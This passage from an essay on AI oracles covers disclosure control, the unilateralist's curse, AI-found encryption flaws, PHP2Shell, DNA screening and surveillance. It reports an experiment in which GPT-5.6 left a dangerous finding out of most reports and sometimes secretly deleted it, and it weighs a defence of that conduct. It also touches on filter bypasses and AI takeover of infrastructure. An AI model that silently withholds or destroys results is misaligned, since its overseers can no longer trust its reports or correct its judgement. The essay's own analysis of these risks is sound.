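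Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no recipe for ruin exists, so that p is zero for everyone, and a 10 per cent chance that one does and p is one in 100,000. The average is still one in a million. But with a million users, the chance of catastrophe in the first year is now only about 10 per cent, because every user's risk depends on whether a recipe exists.

Alternatively, suppose a recipe exists and 999,999 of the users would never use it, but one is able and determined to. The average is again one in a million, but a catastrophe is certain. Sotos acknowledges that, in his model, civilization has no time left once a single capable person has decided to end it, for instance someone who learned the skills for that purpose. He leaves open whether anything short of perfect surveillance could rule this out.

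Controls can also fail for everyone at once. If a billion users make a total of 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly, a filter that fails completely for nine hours every year lets through about one attempt a year on average. The chance that at least one gets through in a given year is then 63 per cent, as before. If the filter instead fails completely for one year in a thousand, that chance is only 0.1 per cent. Both filters stop 99.9 per cent of attempts in the long run. Repairing bypasses quickly therefore helps a developer much more if bypasses are rare than if someone finds a new one every few months.

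The formula doesn't account for how people respond to earlier attacks. One attack can inspire others, as mass shootings sometimes do, so dangerous years may come in clusters. A failed attack can make later ones less likely if it leads governments to tighten controls before anyone succeeds, which is how societies have dealt with most dangerous technologies.

Vetting would help most if the danger came from a few determined people, because refusing one of them would remove most of the risk. But these people would also have the strongest reasons to lie about why they want access, keep looking for a way past the filters, or wait a few months for an open-weight model without filters.

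## Who should decide what an oracle reveals?

Somebody has to set the limits on what an oracle may tell people. It could be the person asking, the company that built it, a government, scientists who know the subject, or the AI itself.

Nielsen thinks it would still matter who decides what an aligned oracle reveals, because an obedient oracle serves whoever commands it. Many people hope it won't matter, because a well-behaved system would do no harm whoever ran it. In a postscript to his 2025 essay, Nielsen compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms probably help, but a swimmer who cares only about her arms will eventually get slower. He thinks many people who work on safety confuse controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it.

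He also thinks alignment work has sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give more of the kinds of answers people prefer. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the method made ChatGPT polite enough to sell to the public. ChatGPT's success then drew enormous sums of money into a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen argues that companies will keep paying for this kind of safety, but that the market pays far too little for work that stops dangerous technologies from spreading.

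The example shows that safety research can speed up AI, but not by how much. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot had a reason to make it polite, and might have found a way without help from people worried about catastrophe. Nielsen goes far beyond this example when he says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he adds that he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong.

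### Could an aligned AI decline dangerous research?

One reader of the essay replied that alignment need not mean obedience. Developers could train a superintelligence to follow a principle, such as never developing a technology that human institutions cannot keep up with. People have often foreseen such dangers early, as Szilard did with the chain reaction and biologists with mirror bacteria. A superintelligence should be able to foresee at least as much, and could then refuse to do the research.

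This may be true of one system, but Nielsen is worried about all of them. He argues that other people would build their own and disagree about what those systems should refuse, unless a single organization with an aligned superintelligence dominated everyone else. Szilard is also an awkward example of restraint. He foresaw the bomb, then urged the United States to work on it because he feared that Germany would build one first.

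Another reader argued that protective technologies only delay the danger, while an aligned superintelligence could be more reliable than any human institution and protect people permanently. But it would probably have to overrule governments to do that, so governments would try to stop anyone from building it.

The reader who proposed the principle also thought Nielsen had neglected a danger that doesn't require a recipe for ruin. AI systems could gradually take over much of the world's infrastructure, using robots like those that exist today. If the systems then acted together against people, which alignment work is meant to prevent, they could deprive everyone of basic necessities.

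Nielsen says enormous destructive power is dangerous whether people or machines hold it, so he does not consider loss of human control the fundamental issue, though he does not deny that it might happen. But whether people can control a superintelligence does affect what they should do. If they can, they need to agree on who commands it. If they cannot, no human will decide what it reveals, and it would be better not to build it.

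### An oracle without goals

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues designed their "Scientist AI" to avoid the danger of a machine that pursues its own aims. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for their uncertainty. Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI as a guard on other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and a filter would block the action if the probability was too high.

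A filter of this kind can also withhold answers, but somebody has to decide which harms count and how much risk is too much. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will use an answer to poison people, and a 50 per cent chance that it will lead to a new medicine. An honest predictor can supply both numbers, but they don't settle whether to release the answer, because that also depends on how people value the medicine and the lives at risk.

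A system without goals also has no moral objection to helping someone do harm. If a murderer got hold of a Scientist AI and removed the filter, it would answer him as accurately as anyone else who asked. He could ask which action was most likely to achieve his aim, carry it out himself, and then ask about the next one. Bengio's proposal could therefore protect people from an AI system with bad aims, but it leaves open how to deal with people who would use the system to do harm.

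### Trusting the users

Users know why they are asking, and nearly all of them have good reasons. If they decide what the oracle reveals, a patient with a rare disease does not have to convince a company that her question is innocent. Broad access also prevents a small group from keeping the benefits to itself.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access, according to Linford (2026) in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*. His company sells access and so has a commercial interest in this view, but societies often make this kind of trade. Few people want to ban cars, even though they kill more than a million people a year.

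The trade makes sense for cars because each crash kills only a few people and everyone else can learn from it. A recipe for ruin would need only one willing user and might leave no survivors to learn from it. Letting users decide is therefore reasonable for almost every question, but it offers no protection on the few whose answers could end civilization.

### What the companies kept back

A developer is usually the first to see what its most capable model can do and can act on a discovery within hours. Anthropic, for example, warned HAWK's designers weeks before it told the public. But a company can gain from both publicity and secrecy, and outsiders cannot easily check what it is withholding.

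This became a public dispute in late November 2026, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography, according to The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026). He was much less confident about what they were, because he had not seen any details or heard directly from anyone at a company.

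Other researchers had heard rumours, which they considered well attested, of a way to break public-key cryptography in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. If the power were three, doubling a key's length would make it only eight times as hard to break, so longer keys would give little protection.

Experts disagreed about how seriously to take this. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy suggested that people might be avoiding the subject because someone had already solved the problem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, doubted that any discovery would "undo encryption by the end of the week". On 25 November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation that either OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring method.

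Anthropic published its lattice papers five days later. Aaronson wondered why it had not released the main one as soon as the rumours began, since the attack threatened nobody in the near future. People had criticized him for spreading rumours, and one had demanded that his university fire him. He replied that he had only answered his readers' questions honestly, as he had done for 21 years. If he had suddenly refused to comment, they might have guessed anyway that something was going on.

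Even the paper's title was hard to keep secret. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a scrambled version of a text that is hard to unscramble, but anyone who has the right text can check that it matches. Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched the hash.

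On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had made other discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic systems that keep the internet secure. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice papers, and NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

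Aaronson was therefore right that the companies were holding something back. The polynomial-time method is still a rumour, because the companies have not said which systems are weak or how fast an attack would be. They say they told the government promptly, but they have not given the dates, so outsiders cannot check.

In a Substack post, Graham Lovelace complained that none of the companies had stopped to ask, "Should we be doing this?", and that everyone else now had to deal with the consequences. The companies reply that the weaknesses had always existed, that researchers elsewhere could find them too, and that finding them early gives defenders time. This is a good argument when people already rely on a flawed system and can replace it. It would be much weaker for a recipe for ruin with no defence, because finding it early would help nobody prepare.

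### Governments as gatekeepers

A government can make and enforce rules for every developer in its territory. It may also have intelligence about who is trying to obtain a dangerous technology. In a democracy, voters can remove the government from office.

The US government was already influencing AI releases in the summer of 2026. It directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, and then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. It released the model to the public on 9 July, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today* objected that everyone outside the chosen group was "behind the frontier".

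A government may also want to use the answers itself. The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American communications and breaks into those of other countries, so when a company tells it about a weakness in widely used encryption, it has reasons both to warn people and to keep quiet. It faced this choice with a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it reportedly exploited for years without telling Microsoft. Somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted hospitals across England.

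This time the NSA issued a warning. On 2 December, after private warnings from AI companies, it urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The NSA and two other government bodies also said the companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The warning does not show whether the NSA is also using the weaknesses to spy.

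Congress is considering a more formal role for the government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of the most capable models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would do:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
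- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

These powers mainly concern models, but a single answer can be dangerous before its model is released. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in encryption with unreleased models, so a rule that took effect only at release would have applied too late. Evaluators inside the companies might have learned of the discoveries before release. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have started until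 about June 2028.

### The power of asking alone

If only one group may consult an oracle, that group gains power over everyone else, even if it never asks about a weapon. In the treasure game of Mattsson and colleagues, when only one player hears the oracle, her rival's expected share falls from a half to a quarter simply because she knows more.

The advantage can also compound. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20 per cent a year with an oracle's advice while the other grows by 5 per cent without it. After 20 years the first is about 14 times as large as the second. A filter that screened only for weapons would not stop a government with sole access to an oracle from asking how to divide its opponents or which of its critics were likely to organize a protest.

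Nielsen suggests that people working on AI safety ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. He thinks the second is nearly always better. This is hard to reconcile with tiered access, which limits misuse by giving answers to only a few people, and so gives those people an advantage over everyone else.

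The two aims conflict less if people treat dangerous answers differently from merely valuable ones. Few people need to know how to make a poison, but an oracle's advice on medicine or business could be open to everyone. Those with access to dangerous answers could be required to record their questions for a court or an independent inspector to examine. This would not prevent abuse by a government that controlled both the courts and the inspectors.

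### Scientists and the unilateralist's curse

Scientists are often the best judges of whether a discovery is real and what someone could do with it. Wheatley's *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (2026) reports that cryptographers formed a review group in November as the rumours spread. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes it as a panel of 21 experts. The group judged Anthropic's quantum attack on lattices to be far from practical. Anthropic agreed, but said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices that the new standards use.

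A panel like this can correct both panic and complacency. But it can assess only what a company chooses to show it, and it cannot stop anyone else from publishing. Scientists also build careers on publishing first, which gives them a reason to underestimate the danger of their own results.

Scientists with good motives can still make a bad decision as a group if each of them acts on their own judgment. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic by chance, and because it takes only one person to act, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

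Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of judging this correctly. If any of them can publish, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

With ten laboratories, the chance of publication is about 65 per cent. But if the five laboratories vote and all accept the majority's decision, publication requires at least three to make the same mistake, and the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent.

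Giving every laboratory a veto can instead block discoveries that should be published. If publication would do more good than harm, and each laboratory again has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will block publication. A veto is therefore best for discoveries that could cause a catastrophe, where wrongly publishing is much worse than wrongly withholding. A majority vote is better when the two mistakes are about equally bad.

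Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others would decide, even if they feel sure of their own judgment. They could talk it over, vote or set a higher standard for acting. If a higher standard cut each of the five laboratories' chance of wrongly publishing to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly published would be about 10 per cent, the same as for one laboratory at the original standard.

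This works only if the laboratories know about each other. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption, and a third company might have found them without telling anyone. The calculation is also valid only if the laboratories' mistakes are independent. If all five asked the same AI model for advice, they could make the same mistake, and a vote would hardly help.

### When the AI keeps quiet

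An AI system that makes a discovery knows about it before anyone else does. It could withhold a recipe for ruin from the person who asked, the company's staff, and the government. No human would then have to resist the temptation to use it. But a developer largely shapes a model's judgment by training it, so leaving the decision to the AI partly means letting the developer decide in advance. Copies of a model would also tend to make the same mistake.

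In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, published on 13 November, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what current models would do. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. It had to report its progress to an organization in the only message it could send. They also told it that these reports often leaked to the military.

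Each scenario contained one main finding and two or three additional ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers tried eight main findings in each field, five of which had both beneficial and harmful uses. One was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The instructions described the findings without mentioning any danger, so the model had to recognize it and decide what to do.

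GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports and also deleted the result in 57 per cent of the episodes. If the two percentages cover the same episodes, it kept the result but did not report it in roughly another 36 per cent. In one episode, it looked through its files, deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, and then reported only the ordinary findings. OpenAI's newer Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and always reported the deletion when they did.

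The discoveries were invented, and a model that suspected this might behave differently with a real discovery. The warning about leaks also gave the models an unusually good reason to keep quiet. Still, the experiment shows that a widely used model would sometimes destroy what it believed was an important result without telling the people it worked for.

One can defend what GPT-5.6 did. If a report is likely to reach an army, even saying that the model left out a fast factoring method reveals that one exists. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard. A scientist in the same position who burned her notes might seem admirable.

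But people who rely on a silent model cannot tell whether it found nothing or withheld something. Suppose a research project has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a dangerous result. If the model always reports such results, a report without one means it found none. If the model withholds 93 per cent of them, the same report lowers the chance that it found one only from 10 per cent to about 9.4 per cent. The report would look the same if the model were withholding results for a bad reason.

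Deletion also prevents people from correcting a mistake. The model might have misjudged the danger, or people might have needed the result as a warning to replace a weak cipher. If another laboratory later found the same method, defenders would have lost time they could have spent replacing the cipher.

A model can honestly withhold a result it considers dangerous if it says that it has done so and why. It can keep the result somewhere safe. This is usually better than silence, because the people responsible can then question the decision. But disclosing the omission also reveals that there is something to find, so the model needs a way to tell those people privately. Szilard had one in the 1930s, when he assigned his chain reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The models in the experiment could only send a report that was likely to leak.

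## Could defences keep up if the knowledge spread?

The strongest optimistic reply to Nielsen's worry is that people could ask an oracle for defences as well as weapons. A complete oracle would know every defence that nature allows. People who want protection vastly outnumber those who want to end civilization, and they have far more money and can work together openly. They could ask which dangers were worst and deal with those before anyone exploited them. Societies have also coped with many dangerous technologies without an oracle's help.

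### How societies have adapted

Nielsen takes this record seriously. His teachers told him that he would probably die from nuclear war, climate change, acid rain, the ozone hole or something similar. In his twenties he realized that many of the predictions he had worried about had not come true. He now thinks pessimists often assume a problem has no solution because they don't know of one.

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were much safer in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand the damage. Governments then agreed on treaties to replace CFCs, the first treaties that every member of the United Nations ratified. Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to profit from them, so it supported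 the change after some hesitation. Nielsen wonders whether the treaties would have succeeded if Du Pont had fought them.

Fire is more like a recipe for ruin, because almost anyone can start one with a match. People protect houses by making them harder to burn, not by trying to make matches that can't burn them down. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, or nearly $1,000 per person. This included spending on flame-resistant materials, meeting building codes and detecting fires.

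Societies might protect themselves from engineered diseases in a similar way. A rich society could probably make its buildings much safer if it had to. Nielsen repeats a half-joking observation that high-containment laboratory space costs roughly as much per square foot as property in San Francisco. He also mentions a speculative idea from the biotechnology entrepreneur Hannu Rajaniemi that people could wear devices that detect germs and adjust the wearer's immune response in real time.

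But people learned fire safety over centuries, largely from disasters. London required brick and stone buildings after the fire of 1666, and other cities could learn from its mistakes because the fire had not destroyed them too. A disaster caused by a recipe for ruin might leave no one able to learn from it.

### Fast discoveries, slow defences

Nielsen's main objection is that defences may be too slow. He expects superintelligence to find unknown threats ten, a hundred or more times as fast as people do. Defending against a new threat often takes a coordinated effort by a whole society, and that effort can only move as fast as the society's institutions.

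Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took far longer to test than to design. The company settled on the design in January 2020, within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, after clinical trials. An AI that supplied the design immediately would have saved at most two days.

A simple formula shows what happens if discovery speeds up and defence does not:

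average number of undefended threats = new threats per year × years needed to defend against each

Suppose a serious new threat appears once every ten years and takes five years to defend against. The world then faces an undefended threat about half the time. If AI raises the rate to two new threats a year and each defence still takes five years, the world faces an average of ten undefended threats at any time. To return to the original level of exposure, people would have to complete each defence in three months.

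AI could speed up some defensive work, such as finding faster ways to test and make vaccines. It would help less with rebuilding millions of homes or persuading governments to sign a treaty. And if Nielsen's "dominant" recipes exist, an honest oracle might answer that the only defence is to avoid the research.

### When more knowledge helps the defender

Whether attackers or defenders gain from more knowledge depends partly on how much each side already has. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

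An army with few soldiers cannot guard a long border, so an invader who gains a few soldiers can look for a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to guard the whole border, no gaps remain.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and that the attacker and defender each have a chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the chance of a successful attack is

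1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

Better AI tools for both sides therefore make this program less safe at first, then safer. When both sides can find every flaw, the defender wins because no flaws are left to exploit.

Complete knowledge may not protect people from every poison, because doctors can't replace a vulnerable body the way programmers replace faulty code. Suppose ten poisons are possible, but antidotes are possible for only nine. Even after both sides have discovered everything, the attacker can still use the tenth.

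*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes a similar point about AI. Even a system that is very good at predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, though one study cannot settle the matter. The danger is greatest in fields where some attacks have no remedy.

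Even in software, the defender wins only if people make and install the repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Suppose the defender in the example finds all ten flaws, but the owner of a server has a 90 per cent chance of installing each repair. An attacker who also knows all ten flaws then has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting in.

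The returns on defence spending can also shrink over time. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which attackers use AI partly to make the defender's AI less effective. The more the defender relies on AI, the more there is for the attacker to undermine, so a defender who starts with an advantage can gradually lose it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defences faced a real test in October 2026, when PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, turned out to have two critical flaws. AI had discovered them, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a website's server without logging in, and then steal its data or change its pages.

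Attackers started before the patches were ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an Amazon report of an attempted attack on 17 October against MadPot, the company's system for observing attacks. Word of the flaws also leaked. The PHP team released emergency patches for four versions of the language on 21 October. Some websites went offline while their owners installed the patches, according to another report that Tsai quotes.

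Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempts to exploit the flaw became widespread shortly after the patches came out. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Servers that are not updated quickly are then in more danger.

*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) reported that attackers had exploited the PHP2Shell flaws, but not in mass attacks. Some breaches were still serious. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to China who used AI to help build the attack and took full control of 25 servers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls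 and targets in four countries. At a European government body, attackers obtained scrambled passwords and the secrets used to generate login codes, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports signs that they had used AI agents.

More flaws came to light after the first repairs. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported one that had no emergency repair. Four weeks later, researchers described another that reopened the original line of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

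Defenders did fairly well, considering how much of the web was exposed. By December, people were asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction. It is hard to tell, because limited damage could mean either that the threat was exaggerated or that the emergency response worked. But the attackers had a head start of at least four days, and AI helped both sides. HAWK's designers had an easier task, because they could withdraw their scheme before anyone used it.

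*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the bug two years earlier. This suggests that finding flaws was not the main difficulty. An oracle that told the maintainers about the bug again would have helped little unless it also persuaded someone to fix it.

### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, one of the main defences is to check what people buy. Customers can order a DNA sequence online and receive the DNA by post. Nielsen reports that, as of 2024, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, made roughly 80 per cent of synthetic DNA. They had voluntarily agreed to check their customers and compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens. If someone without permission orders a sequence too similar to one in the database, the companies refuse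 the order and tell the police.

This method works best on dangers that people already know about. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software missed some harmful proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. They worked with the software's makers to improve it, and it then caught a much larger share, though it still missed some. The study tested detection and did not show that anyone could use the redesigned proteins as weapons.

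The researchers treated the weakness like a software security flaw and arranged for repairs before they published. Nielsen thinks good screening requires this approach. He argues that safety depends less on finding one perfect algorithm than on whether defenders understand more than attackers and respond faster. He also thinks that small, harmless misuse can keep screeners alert, much as a mild infection trains the immune system.

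Defences can also create new dangers. A database of the worst pathogens would help someone who wanted to make them, and people who study defence learn skills they could use to attack. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert who worked on biodefence for the US Army and had helped with the investigation.

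No screening system will catch everything, and some companies do not belong to the consortium. Nielsen therefore recommends several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through, but the extra layers give no added protection against a trick that defeats all three.

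### Building the protection first

If defences take longer to build than attacks, people could try to start on them earlier, which is the aim of Bostrom's policy of differential technological development. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of invention still matters. Ideally, a vaccine comes before the disease it prevents. If that is impossible, a shorter gap between them leaves people unprotected for less time.

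Bostrom recommends work on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes, for example. He admits that this policy offers little lasting protection against a technology that will always be easier to use for an attack than to defend against.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea, defensive acceleration or "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy. Buterin wants people to build technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, better ventilation and more secure software, without giving a central authority control over everyone else. Nielsen sees considerable overlap with Bostrom but says Buterin puts more emphasis on getting markets to reward protective work. Nielsen thinks neither has worked out how to do it.

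Nielsen uses his own term, "coceleration", for speeding up both safety and new capabilities, as long as there is always enough safety for the capabilities people have. He contrasts this with two other views. Some people want to build superintelligence quickly and treat safety as easy, and others think the only answer is to stop. He began close to the second group and has become more sympathetic to coceleration, though he does not claim it will work.

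The condition is hard to meet because someone has to judge how much safety is enough and be able to slow development when there is too little. It is also often unclear which technologies are protective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI built for defence may also speed up attacks. An AI system that helps PHP's maintainers find security flaws can also help a thief find them. Giving the maintainers access first would favour defence more than just inventing the system would.

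### Who would pay?

Companies provide a lot of safety without anyone forcing them to. If an airline's planes crash, passengers notice immediately and fly with someone else. Nielsen says airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years.

Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or falls on other people. Suppose an early-warning system for new diseases costs $1 billion and is worth $10 to each of 300 million people, or $3 billion in total. It is well worth building. But everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so each person has a reason to let others pay, and a company that built it might never get its money back. Software such as PHP has a similar problem, because millions of websites depend on it but their owners can use it for free.

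Governments can use taxes to pay for this kind of protection, as they do for fire brigades. They can also make companies liable for the harm they cause, or tax that harm. Nielsen considers an "AI danger tax", which would make developers pay for the risks they impose on others. Setting the rate would be difficult. Even for carbon dioxide, which people can measure, official American estimates of the damage from each tonne were about $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump and more than $200 under President Biden.

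The danger from an AI system is far harder to price. If a model adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. At $10 million per life, the tax would be $80 billion. If the chance is one in a billion, the tax falls to $80 million, and nobody knows how to tell which chance is closer to the truth. Nielsen suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security flaws, where the damage is easier to see. A tax would also make honest users pay for what a few others might do.

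### Preventive policing

The threat of punishment would not stop everyone from using a recipe for ruin, because some people would use it even if they were certain to get caught. If the materials were in every kitchen, governments could not control those either. Bostrom argues that civilization could then survive only if the police could stop nearly every attempt before it succeeded. The many-users calculation shows why stopping most attempts would not be enough.

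Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software examines the recordings as they arrive. If the wearer seems to be acting suspiciously, an official looks at the footage and can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks savings from lower crime might cover the cost.

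One uncooperative country could undermine the whole system by giving attackers somewhere to work. Bostrom therefore thinks some threats would also require global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

He doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. The warning might come only hours or days before the first attack, perhaps when a blogger explains how to misuse a published result, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off.

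But a government could use the same system to become a tyranny and stay one. It could find its opponents before they had organized, and an intolerant majority could find people with unpopular beliefs in the same way. Even if the system were kept on standby, every later government would be tempted to use it this way. Suppose it removed a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe but carried a 0.5 per cent yearly risk that a tyrant would seize it. Over a century, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and about a 39 per cent chance of creating a tyranny. Whether the system would be worth having depends on the true figures and on whether people could ever overthrow the tyrant.

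Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and does not say whether the benefits outweigh them. He argues that the case for such powers is stronger the more likely it is that the world is vulnerable. Nobody yet knows how likely that is, but the history of secret police gives plenty of evidence about the harm surveillance can do.

### Surveillance with built-in limits

Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that stops catastrophes while leaving everyone at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though "provably" here means with very strong guarantees, not always with a mathematical proof. As far as possible, cryptography would make it technically impossible for the people in charge to see more than they should, so the limits would not depend on trusting them.

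DNA screening gives the clearest example. Nielsen describes three proposals, some of which a project called SecureDNA has put into a prototype:

- **Encrypted screening.** The screening service checks an encrypted version of the order, so it never learns what the customer is making. The company that makes the DNA still has to know the sequence.
- **Sealed records.** The company keeps an encrypted record that it cannot routinely read. If a new disease appears, investigators can check whether it matches any past order. An independent authority then supplies a key to identify the customer, much as a judge issues a search warrant.
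- **A secret list.** The list of dangerous sequences also stays encrypted, so the people who use it for screening cannot read it or leak it.

This would be much better than trusting every company with its customers' secrets. But cryptography cannot stop someone with a gun from demanding the keys, or a government from passing a law that abolishes the limits. Keeping a DNA order private is also much easier than watching everything people do in their homes without giving anyone power over them. Nielsen says nobody yet knows how to build such surveillance on a large scale, and he regards it as a last resort.

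The people watching also have to recognize what they see. Nielsen imagines showing the Manhattan Project to a 19th-century officer, who would see a huge effort to process uranium and have no idea what it was for. Screeners could have the same trouble with a weapon that only an oracle understood. People might later learn from the sealed records who had ordered the parts, but only if enough of them survived the weapon's use.
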